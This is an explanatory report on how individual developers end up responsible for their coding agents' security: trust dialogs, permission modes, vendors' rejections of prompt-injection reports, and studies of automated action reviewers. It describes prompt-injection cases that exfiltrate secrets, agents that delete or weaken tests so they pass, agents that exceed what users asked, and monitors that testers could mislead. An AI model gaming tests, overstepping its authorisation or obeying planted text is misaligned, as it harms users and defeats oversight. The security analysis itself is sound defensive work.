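# Individual developers as the security operators of their coding agents

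## What a coding agent can reach, and what it leaves the developer to decide

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, reads files, runs commands and uses the network to finish a task. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot are among the most widely used. Earlier coding assistants suggested lines for a programmer to accept or ignore, while an agent takes a request such as "make this test pass", works on it alone and returns a finished change.

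Many developers run a coding agent on their own machine, where it usually has the same access to files, networks and passwords as they do. Somebody has to decide what the agent may access, which of its actions need review, and what to do if a password leaks. In a large company, a security team makes most decisions of this kind, but with a coding agent they tend to fall to the developer, who may not notice making them.

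### How common agents have become

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents and a smaller survey from April 2026 in which 59% did. Both figures appear in *Agents on a leash* (2026), a blog post from Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. The 31%, from the site's 2025 Developer Survey, combines daily users (14%), weekly users (9%) and less frequent users (8%). The smaller survey polled 1,100 developers and other working professionals, 37% of whom used agents daily.

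Neither figure is specific to coding agents, because the question covered AI agents at work, "development or otherwise". The two groups of respondents probably also differ, since the share who used no AI tools rose from 14% to 21% between the surveys even though the share who used agents daily more than doubled.

In a newer and larger survey, JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents at least weekly and 68% daily between May and July 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published in October with more than 30,000 respondents, reports 66% using coding agents, but that is a share of the people who use AI, so it does not continue the series from 31% to 59%. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents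 choose to take part and that the site reworded its question about AI in 2026. The exact level is uncertain, but it seems safe to say that most professional developers now use coding agents and that many do so every day.

### One task, from request to finished change

Suppose a developer has cloned somebody else's repository, which means copying the project onto a laptop, and wants to make a failing test pass. A test is a small program that checks whether a larger one behaves as it should. The developer opens a terminal in the project's folder and starts Claude Code.

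Claude Code first shows a dialog asking whether the user trusts the contents of the folder. According to Anthropic's security documentation, the agent saves a "yes" for that directory. The project may also include its own list of MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to an outside tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol. Those servers have a separate approval prompt.

The developer types one sentence asking for the fix. The agent reads the test, the code it checks, and usually a good deal more, such as the README and any rules files. Rules files, with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, hold standing instructions for agents, and in a cloned repository a stranger may have written them. The agent sends what it reads over the network to the company that runs the model. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists open files, project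 structure and terminal output among the things sent this way, and warns that credentials may be sent too. Listing a private file in `.gitignore` doesn't stop the agent from reading it, because `.gitignore` only tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out of a project's history, and the agent reads directly from the disk.

Next the agent runs the test with a shell command, a line of text that the operating system carries out for whoever has logged in. The repository's code now runs on the laptop with the developer's rights, just as it would if the developer ran the test by hand. The error message goes back to the agent and on to the model provider. If it points to a missing package, the agent proposes installing one, which would bring in more code from the internet. OWASP notes that models frequently suggest packages that do not exist, and that attackers publish malicious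 packages under the invented names.

The agent then edits the code and runs the test again. This time it passes, perhaps because the agent fixed the bug, but OWASP also describes agents that make a failing test pass by deleting it or weakening what it checks, and agents that change build settings without being asked. If the developer wants the change published, the agent pushes it to the shared repository with the developer's Git login.

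When the agent finishes, the developer looks at a diff, the list of lines that changed. The diff records edits well, but it doesn't show which files the agent read or what it sent. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose a secret without leaving any trace in the resulting code.

### What the developer's account opens

Every local step of that task ran under the developer's account. Operating systems are fairly good at protecting a user's files from other users, but they do much less to protect them from programs the user has started. For example, Claude Code stores its own keys in the system's password store on a Mac, when it is available. On Linux, it stores them in a file that only the owner's account can open, and any command the agent runs belongs to that account.

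What lies within reach varies from one laptop to the next. Typically it includes:

- **Other projects.** The cloned repository often sits beside folders for an employer or for clients. Of the 203 agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2026, 52% worked on proprietary or confidential code and 49% with sensitive data.
- **Key files.** SSH keys log a developer in to servers and code-hosting sites, often without a password.
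- **Cloud credentials.** The settings of cloud command-line tools, and the `.env` files in which many projects keep passwords, can open databases and rented servers.
- **Shell history.** This file records past commands, along with any password that the developer once typed into one.
- **The company network.** A laptop with a connection to the office can reach internal sites and systems that are invisible from outside.

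The last item matters most to an employer. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan argue from their work at the consultancy Thoughtworks that developers need unusually wide privileges to do their jobs. An attacker who gains control of a coding assistant can therefore move from the developer's laptop to the production systems that serve customers.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before its file tools read or write outside the project folder. This boundary is only a permission prompt, and Anthropic says that an approved shell command "can still write anywhere your user account can". A sandbox, which uses the operating system, a container or a virtual machine to restrict what the agent can reach, is a separate feature.

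### Prompts, rules and planted text

A permission prompt is the agent's request that the user approve one action before it runs. In Manual mode, Claude Code lists files and checks the state of the repository without asking, but it asks for permission before running the test. The developer can approve the command once or from then on.

Approving a kind of command for future use creates an allow rule, a saved setting that lets such commands run without a prompt. Developers can easily make these rules broader than they need. For example, a developer who allows `curl *` to fetch one documentation page has allowed that download command for every address on the internet.

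Approval fatigue is the decline in a developer's attention as they answer many prompts. After approving thirty harmless requests to run the tests, a developer might approve a change to a deployment script just as automatically. Gumbley and Ryan also use the term for when developers come to accept generated code without checking it.

Developers can easily confuse two different ways of avoiding most prompts, automated review and bypass mode. In automated review, a separate model allows or blocks each action in the user's place. Anthropic's version, auto mode, is now the built-in starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and in the editor VS Code, so a developer has to choose Manual mode to get the prompts described above. Bypass mode has neither prompts nor automated review. If a developer turns it on so that the agent can work through a long list of failing tests without stopping, no person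 or model checks the commands before they run. In Claude Code, the option that starts bypass mode has "dangerously" in its name. OWASP believes that many developers run agents with automatic approval, though it gives no number.

What an agent can reach matters more because agents don't always follow their users. Prompt injection is text planted in a file, web page or tool output that redirects the agent from the user's task. A model receives both the user's request and the contents of files as text, and it has no dependable way to tell which words carry the user's authority. A bug report on a public project might contain a hidden instruction to send a password to a stranger. When the developer asks the agent to fix the bug, the agent reads the report and follows the instruction. Anthropic lists several safeguards against prompt injection but says that no system is completely immune.

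Inherited access and prompt injection make each other more dangerous. Programs running under a developer's account had broad access before agents existed, but they mostly did what their code specified. An agent chooses its next action based on what it has just read, and in a cloned repository, much of that was written by people the developer has never met.

### The developer as security operator

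A security operator is whoever sets access rules, holds credentials, reviews risky actions and responds when something goes wrong. A person can have these duties without holding the job title or having heard of the role.

In Anthropic's cloud sessions, Anthropic does much of the security work. The agent runs in an isolated virtual machine that Anthropic manages, with network access limited by default. The developer's GitHub credentials never enter the machine, and Anthropic logs every operation. A developer who runs the same agent on a laptop is responsible for most of these arrangements.

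A growing share of developers have nobody to pass these security decisions to. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 10.5% of its survey respondents worked alone, up from 3.9% a year earlier, and a further 16.8% worked in organisations of fewer than 20 people. Few in either group are likely to have a security team.

| Duty | What the developer settles | Why it is easy to miss as a security decision |
|---|---|---|
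| Choosing a permission mode | Which actions run before a person has seen them | It looks like a preference about interruptions, and leaving the setting alone is also a choice |
| Answering the trust dialog | Whether the agent may work with whatever the folder holds | It appears before any work has begun, much like a licence screen |
| Picking plugins and MCP servers | Which outside programs and services the agent can use | It feels like adding an extension to an editor |
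| Storing secrets | Which passwords, keys and tokens lie where the agent can read them | Most developers settled this long before they installed an agent |
| Approving actions | Whether a command, download or edit goes ahead | The developer is thinking about whether it will fix the test |
| Updating | How long known flaws stay open, and which defaults apply | It passes for routine upkeep |
| Responding to a leak | Which secrets to cancel and replace, and whom to tell | Nothing visibly breaks, so there may seem to be nothing to respond to |

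Developers can mistake a plugin or MCP server's listing in a vendor's directory for a safety check. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not security-audit any MCP server. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of the developers in its scan had at least one MCP server, and one in seven of those had at least one security finding in their setup. It also reports that 43% ran two or more AI coding tools, each of which can have its own permissions to set. Snyk sells products for this problem, and a "finding" is not a break-in, so the figures are better evidence of how much developers have to look after than of harm. OWASP also warns that an MCP server can change what its tools do after the developer has accepted it.

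Developers do take up some of these duties. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricted the agent's access. Only 20% logged or audited what the agent did, which leaves the rest with little evidence to examine after a suspected leak. When asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% chose that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% chose that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to watch mainly for bad work, which is sensible, but an agent can do good work and still send a password somewhere it should not go.

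OWASP assigns responsibility for the code to the developer who accepts and commits it. There is less agreement about who should handle the security work around the agent. One view is that users should make the decisions and take responsibility for the result, since they chose the tool and know what is on their machine. Another is that an automated reviewer from the vendor should judge each action, because a model does not tire of repeated prompts. A third is that the agent's access should be limited from the start, so that a wrong decision by anyone does less damage. The fourth is that employers, platforms and the law should take on more of the burden, because individuals have neither the time nor the information to handle it alone.

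## The view that the user decides and is responsible for the choice

Vendors of coding agents often reject security reports because the user chose to trust the material that caused the harm. The fullest statement of this view is GitHub's *Raising the bar*, a post about its bug bounty programme. GitHub says that when somebody clones a malicious repository or asks an AI tool to analyse untrusted code, "the security boundary is the user's decision to trust that content". It makes users responsible for most of what a security operator does, which includes choosing which code to trust, reviewing code before running it, and managing their own tokens, stored credentials and local security settings.

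Companies that sell agents stand to benefit from this position, but the argument for it is serious and each of its premises is worth testing.

### The argument

An agent is a local development tool, much like a shell, the program that runs the commands a developer types. A shell will run a script that deletes all the user's files, and few people would call that a flaw in the shell. Other tools also run a project's code once a developer has chosen to work on it. GitHub gives the example of Git hooks, small programs that Git starts at set moments, and describes them as "how Git works by design". An agent needs to be able to run a project's code to make a failing test pass.

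Only the user knows which code and web pages deserve trust. The user usually knows where a project came from and why it is on the laptop, while the agent's vendor cannot tell from the files whether a repository belongs to a colleague, a client or a stranger. GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and scans them for malicious content, but it warns that some are harmful.

A developer who answers yes to the agent's trust dialog has made a decision, and the agent acts on it.

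Finally, a vendor must limit its threat model, which states which attacks its product should withstand and so which reports it treats as flaws. If every harmful repository counted as a flaw in every tool that opened it, the list of flaws would be endless. GitHub says that reports have multiplied over the past year, many with no demonstrated impact, and that some companies have closed their bounty programmes. A clear limit lets engineers concentrate on attacks that get around the user's decision.

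If all of this is right, the vendor's duty is to ask users whether they trust a folder and to respect the answer, and anything that then happens because the folder was trusted is the result of the user's choice.

### How vendors have applied it

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave an early example of this view. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that Copilot's chat in VS Code could send the contents of a file to an outside website. On 3 October 2025 Microsoft replied that this was not a security vulnerability, because the behaviour matched the intended design of workspace trust, VS Code's version of the trust dialog. Tenable acknowledges that the attack did not work every time and that some steps needed the user's approval, though it thinks a hurried user might give it. Microsoft later told Tenable that it was sharing the information with its engineers, even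 though it had not accepted that the behaviour was a vulnerability.

Anthropic's refusal in spring 2026 is better documented. *TrustFall*, published in May by Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services, showed that a malicious repository could run a program with the developer's full privileges as soon as the developer accepted Claude Code's trust dialog. Anthropic's security team declined the report as outside its threat model. Anthropic holds that a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's entire configuration, including any MCP servers that come with it, so the agent is working as designed when it runs them. It would treat a program that ran before the user answered as a flaw, and it had fixed one of this kind in October 2025.

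Adversa AI and Anthropic agree about what the software does. Adversa AI also accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary where it likes, but objects that users don't learn what they are agreeing to.

In August, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to content added to a folder after the user has trusted it. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a stranger's proposed change to a project could give an attacker control of a maintainer's computer, even if the maintainer had trusted the project months earlier. Anthropic replied that trust in a folder also covers whatever the user later checks out into it, including other branches (parallel versions of the project), and that VS Code's workspace trust works the same way.

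In October 2026, GitHub also faced a report about Copilot CLI, the version of Copilot that runs in a terminal. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test by Adversa AI in which the agent sent a file of production secrets to an outside server while running in Autopilot, a mode where it does not stop to ask. GitHub declined to treat the result as a vulnerability. According to Heaton, a technology consultant, GitHub told the news site The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

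Anthropic and GitHub rely on different kinds of consent. Anthropic's users had at least answered a question about trust. In the Copilot case, GitHub inferred trust from the user's request to read a web page, even though people often read pages they don't trust.

### Whether an agent is like a shell

The comparison with a shell fits TrustFall fairly well. Adversa AI itself traces the problem to developers' old convention that opening a project means consenting to whatever it runs in the shell. Building a stranger's project by hand carries a similar risk, and developers did it long before agents existed.

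This view fits the Copilot dispute much less well, because the outcome depended on which AI model handled the session. Heaton reports that one model carried out the planted instructions in half of the attempts, while two others refused. Adversa AI says that a user who leaves model selection on Auto "does not choose, and does not see" which model does the work. A developer can't learn what an agent will do with a page the way they can learn what a shell command does, because the agent's behavior may change when the vendor picks a different model.

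The user in that case asked the agent to read something, not to send passwords away. An agent's susceptibility to prompt injection is a weakness in the product, even if no vendor yet knows how to remove it. A user can reasonably be expected to know about the weakness in general, but that doesn't mean the user chose the result.

### What the user knows, and what the software knows

Developers tend to know more than a vendor about where their code came from, but they often know much less about what is in it. Somebody might clone a project from a university lab they admire without realising that it includes an MCP server. The agent's software can quickly detect the server by reading the configuration files. A good decision requires both kinds of knowledge, and the user can only combine them if the software shows what it has found.

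GitHub's claim that cloning a repository is an act of trust also fits poorly with what developers do. They clone projects to see whether they are any good, and asking an agent to look through unfamiliar code is a sensible way to find out. Yet GitHub lists that request among the ways users show trust. The maintainer in the Immersive Labs case was in a similar position, because maintainers review a stranger's change to decide whether to accept it. The article argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone might propose for it. That seems right, and it means that a user's one-time answer about the code as it stood that day is a poor guide to what they think of code that arrives later.

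### Whether the user gave informed consent

This view depends mostly on the claim that the user agreed. Adversa AI compared the trust dialogs of four agents that run in a terminal. All four preselected the accepting answer, so the user could accept by pressing Enter once, and all four then started the MCP servers that the project had defined. The agents differed in how much the user could learn before accepting.

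| Agent | Warning about MCP servers | List of the servers by name | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No, only a general question about trusting the folder | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No, only a general question about trusting the folder | No | Yes |

With Gemini CLI, a developer might notice an unfamiliar server name and stop. The name is weak evidence because the project's author chose it, but it gives the developer something to ask about. Users of Claude Code and Copilot CLI had no sign that a server was about to start.

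Claude Code's dialog read "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It added that the agent would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Adversa AI objects that "here" understates what the user is allowing, because an MCP server runs with all the rights of the user's account and can act well beyond the folder. The company argues that a reasonable user would think the question was about the code inside the folder.

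In older versions of Claude Code, the dialog included a warning that the project's MCP configuration could run code, and a third choice, to trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off. Anthropic dropped the warning and the third choice in version 2.1.

Anthropic has itself treated an unclear trust warning as a security flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025), a vulnerability database entry, reproduces a September 2025 advisory about Claude Code's trust dialog, which then read "Do you trust the files in this folder?" According to the advisory, the dialog did not properly explain that answering yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again. The entry rates the flaw's severity as high, at 8.7 out of 10. Anthropic reworded the warning, and users with automatic updates received the new text.

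The advisory does not flatly contradict Anthropic's answer to TrustFall. The 2025 wording omitted that the agent would execute files and the newer wording includes it, so Anthropic could say that it has kept its promise. But the advisory makes sense only if users who say yes agree to no more than the question makes clear. By that standard, a user who reads about files "here" has not agreed to start a program that can read everything in the account.

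When a project's own settings request bypass mode, Claude Code shows the user a separate red warning with "No, exit" already selected, but it shows no such warning for MCP servers. Adversa AI thinks MCP servers deserve at least as strong a warning, because a server starts at once, whereas in bypass mode the model still has to decide to do something harmful. Anthropic answered that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that adding a red warning to one doesn't imply that the other is missing a boundary. That may be a fair account of the design, but it doesn't help a user who sees a stern warning before one risk and none before another that is arguably greater.

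Consent is weaker still when an agent doesn't ask a question it led the user to expect. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* reports that in February 2026 the agent could download and run malware without asking for approval. Its opening dialog had read "With your permission, Copilot may execute code or bash commands in this folder." Users who accepted did so on the understanding that Copilot would ask again before doing anything risky. GitHub confirmed the finding but closed the report a day later as a "known issue that does not present a significant security risk", adding that it might become stricter in future. If the user's decision is the boundary, this ought to have counted as a breach, because the user never got to decide whether the command should run.

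Anthropic has been more consistent on this point. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic fixed one flaw that let a project start MCP servers before the trust dialog appeared and another that let a project skip the dialog. Both fixes follow from the idea that the user must decide first. But that idea is of little help when Claude Code runs on an automated build server, where no dialog appears because nobody is there to see it. Any consent has to come from whoever set up the automation.

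### What has changed since the comparison

Anthropic says in its current documentation that a project's MCP servers have their own approval prompt, although some sessions skip it. This is not evidence that Anthropic has fixed the problem, because it had already promised in an October 2025 version of *How we approach security* that new MCP servers would "require trust verification", and Adversa AI got its result some months later. In its August reply to Immersive Labs, Anthropic also maintained that one approval covers the project's configuration.

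Honouring settings that come with a project has a practical benefit. Anthropic recommends storing permissions and MCP servers in these settings when a team wants to share them, so that a new colleague gets a working set-up by cloning the repository. Adversa AI would let teams keep sharing a list of servers but would have each developer opt in through settings stored outside the project. Opting in would take a colleague perhaps a minute, once, which seems a minor inconvenience.

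Google's dialog is the most detailed. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI scans a folder before the user chooses and lists the custom commands, MCP servers, hooks and skills it finds, along with any project settings that would override the user's own. GitHub has instead focused on local sandboxing for Copilot, and announced its general release on 7 October 2026 (GitHub, 2026). When GitHub introduced the feature in September, it said that sandboxing is off by default in the Copilot app, so the user also decides whether to turn it on.

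### Whether better warnings would help

Defenders of short dialogs can reply that people don't read long ones. The Immersive Labs writer wants Claude Code to ask again whenever files that can run code have changed since the user trusted them, but he admits that some users would click straight through the new prompts. Adversa AI believes that developers already dismiss such prompts dozens of times a week. We would need survey and usage data to know how carefully people answer them, but suppose the reply is correct and most developers press Enter without reading.

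If users do not read the dialog, adding text to it would achieve little. It would also weaken the view that the user decides, because their approval would be poor evidence that they agreed to anything. A vendor therefore cannot defend a vague dialog by saying that nobody reads it and still rely on the user's answer.

Changing the default should work better than adding text, because it protects people who don't read the text. Adversa AI proposes, among other remedies, a separate question about MCP servers with refusal already selected. A developer who presses Enter out of habit would then open the project with its servers off. The protection might fade for people who open many projects with servers, because some would soon learn to press a different key. For everyone else, an unexpected server would stay off until they went looking for it.

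Another reply is that an agent which refuses unknown code is of little use. Developers routinely work with strangers' code, and much of an agent's appeal is that it can make sense of an unfamiliar project. In VS Code, declining to trust a folder leads to Restricted Mode. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* says this mode disables or limits AI agents, the terminal and several other features. An article in The Stack on security flaws in Copilot's chat notes that requiring approval even for supposedly safe tools would make the system tedious.

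A writer at Immersive Labs complains that there is "no middle ground". This is a good objection to refusing unknown code outright, but it also shows how little choice the user has. If saying no means working without the agent, a developer who needs the agent will say yes, whatever the dialog contains.

Gemini CLI offers a middle ground between trusting a folder and refusing to work in it. Google says that in an untrusted folder, MCP servers do not connect, custom commands do not load, and the agent asks before it uses any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic acceptance elsewhere. A developer can look around a strange project in this state and grant trust later. The many permission prompts cause approval fatigue, so this state probably suits a first look better than a day's work. Claude Code used to let users trust a folder with its MCP servers off, which was less restrictive and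 might have suited more people.

### Where the limit should fall

The view's strongest premise is that a vendor must limit its threat model somewhere. No agent can protect a user who knowingly runs hostile code, and a bounty programme needs rules about what it will reward. But the need for a limit doesn't show that the limit belongs at a single press of Enter. Nor does it excuse a poor dialog, because Anthropic could keep its boundary where it is and still restore the warning it removed. A company that calls a report "outside our threat model" is deciding whether to treat it as a flaw in its product. Who should bear the loss is a separate question, and contract terms and product law also bear on it.

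The claim about the user's knowledge holds in a narrower form, which is that users are usually the best judges of where a project came from and why they want it. It is reasonable to hold them responsible for a choice if they could see what it would allow and had a workable alternative. A developer who turns on bypass mode after reading a red warning meets that test, and one who reads Gemini CLI's list and trusts the folder anyway more or less meets it. A developer who accepted the Claude Code dialog that Adversa AI tested does not meet it, at least for the MCP servers.

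Developers who want to take full responsibility can already restrict their own agents. Adversa AI notes that Claude Code accepts managed settings, which an administrator sets and the individual user cannot change, and that developers can act as administrators of their own laptops. One correctly placed file stops every project they clone from enabling its own MCP servers. This takes a few minutes, but only developers who already know about the problem would think to do it, and Adversa AI believes that most install the tool and accept the defaults.

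## The view that an automated reviewer should decide for the user

If most developers accept the defaults, the vendor largely decides who reviews an agent's actions by choosing the starting mode. Until August 2026, Claude Code started in Manual mode and the user answered each permission prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI now argue that automated review should replace most of those prompts.

### The case for a second model

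The case for an automated reviewer starts with how users handle permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, and that many have saved very broad allow rules or used bypass mode. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar pattern at OpenAI and argue that constant prompts harm security, because frustrated users turn the checks off, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which covers any Python program.

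Trębacz and colleagues also give a reason for using a separate model. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. The reviewer doesn't tire and is available when the developer is asleep. Vorwerck (2026) points out in *Running auto mode in production* that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

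If all of this is right, automated review is safer than having no prompts or prompts that nobody reads. But the approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or delivery pressure, so they are poor evidence that users want those decisions automated. The case for automated review therefore depends on how people and models handle the few dangerous requests.

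### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists auto mode as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it on the Team plan as a "middle path" between frequent prompts and bypass mode, but still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual Pro and Max plans and on the Team plan. Users who had chosen another default kept it, although some were asked once whether to switch.

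Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. According to its changelog, auto mode became the default on 25 September for interactive sessions through third-party providers, and on 28 September for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Administrators can still turn it off, and organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in Manual mode.

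On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for Pro, Max and Team plans in most other Claude apps the following week. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for them. By late October, the enterprise default had changed in the terminal and VS Code, but not yet across the other apps.

### What happens to an action in auto mode

Suppose the developer with the failing test now uses auto mode. The first check, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is a probe on Anthropic's servers that looks for prompt injection in the file contents, web pages and command output the agent reads. When the probe detects a likely attack, it adds a warning before the agent receives the text, but it doesn't block the text.

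When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code applies the user's own rules first. A narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets the command run without review. Claude Code ignores rules that would allow almost any code to run, because otherwise the riskiest commands would never reach the reviewer. Reading files and editing most files inside the project need no review, since the developer can inspect the edits later through version control. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code prompts the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project.

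Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, go to a model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Its first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage looks at the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier at launch on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

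The classifier gets the user's messages, the contents of CLAUDE.md, and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and it leaves out file contents and command output because attackers can plant instructions there. Without this information, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. CLAUDE.md may also weaken the protection when it comes with a stranger's repository.

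Anthropic described more than twenty default block rules at launch, in four groups:

- **Destroying or leaking data**, such as mass-deleting cloud storage or sending internal data outside.
- **Weakening security**, such as turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions.
- **Crossing trust boundaries**, such as running code from an outside repository or searching credential stores for a usable key.
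- **Bypassing review or affecting other people**, such as deploying to production or changing jobs the agent didn't create.

The classifier checks an action against these rules, then against a list of exceptions, such as installing a package the project already lists, and then against what the user asked for. The user can override some blocks, but only by naming the specific danger. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite a branch's history, because the user hasn't named the branch. Anthropic says the classifier should never approve sending secrets or private code outside, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

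When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In an unattended run, the agent continues without the blocked action.

A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block, but it doesn't save it as a rule and instead rereads the conversation each time it checks an action. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the limit can be lost. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must not happen.

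### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. The agent works in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer mainly considers requests to act outside the sandbox's limits, such as opening a blocked network connection or editing a file outside the permitted folders. It also reviews some tool calls that need approval. Actions the sandbox already allows run without review.

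Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the division with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the rest would have interrupted a user in manual mode. Of those 720, the automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer normally receives command output and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. This access gives it a better chance of finding out what a command would affect, but also exposes it to planted text. Neither company's choice is obviously better, and Anthropic says adding this extra material made its own classifier worse at catching agents that had gone too far.

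Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. The user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer reviews the retry and may refuse it again.

On OpenAI's artificial test cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions in which the agent overreached. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of those extra misses were not very serious. They also say that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

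### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence comes from an experiment that compared people with the classifier on the same commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

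The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

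In this study, a person checking after the classifier would have caught only 6 of its 116 misses, about 5%, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

People might do better if they saw fewer prompts. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But even 17% is low, and tiredness can't explain why testers missed so many commands at the start.

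The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose own database could be deleted by a single command has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction.

The prompts may also have been part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and identifies 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. Prompts typically show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever that script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes an automated approver that receives a report of the command's effects as well as the command itself. The system keeps the result only if the approver allows it. People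 might catch more if they had the same report.

Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a few dozen, the classifier's score depends on far fewer than 1,053 distinct cases. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low rate of false alarms at launch makes it unlikely that the classifier scored well just by blocking too much. The gap is so wide that none of these problems is likely to reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands.

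### Evidence from real sessions

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, it tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without intending it to overwrite the branch's history.

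The second stage causes some of these misses, because the more careful reasoning that removes false alarms also lets more dangerous actions through. The first stage alone missed 6.6%. Anthropic accepted the additional misses because frequent false alarms would have made long tasks impractical.

Anthropic also compared real manual and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of them for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

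The difference is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused less harm. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in skills and tasks. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If its systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

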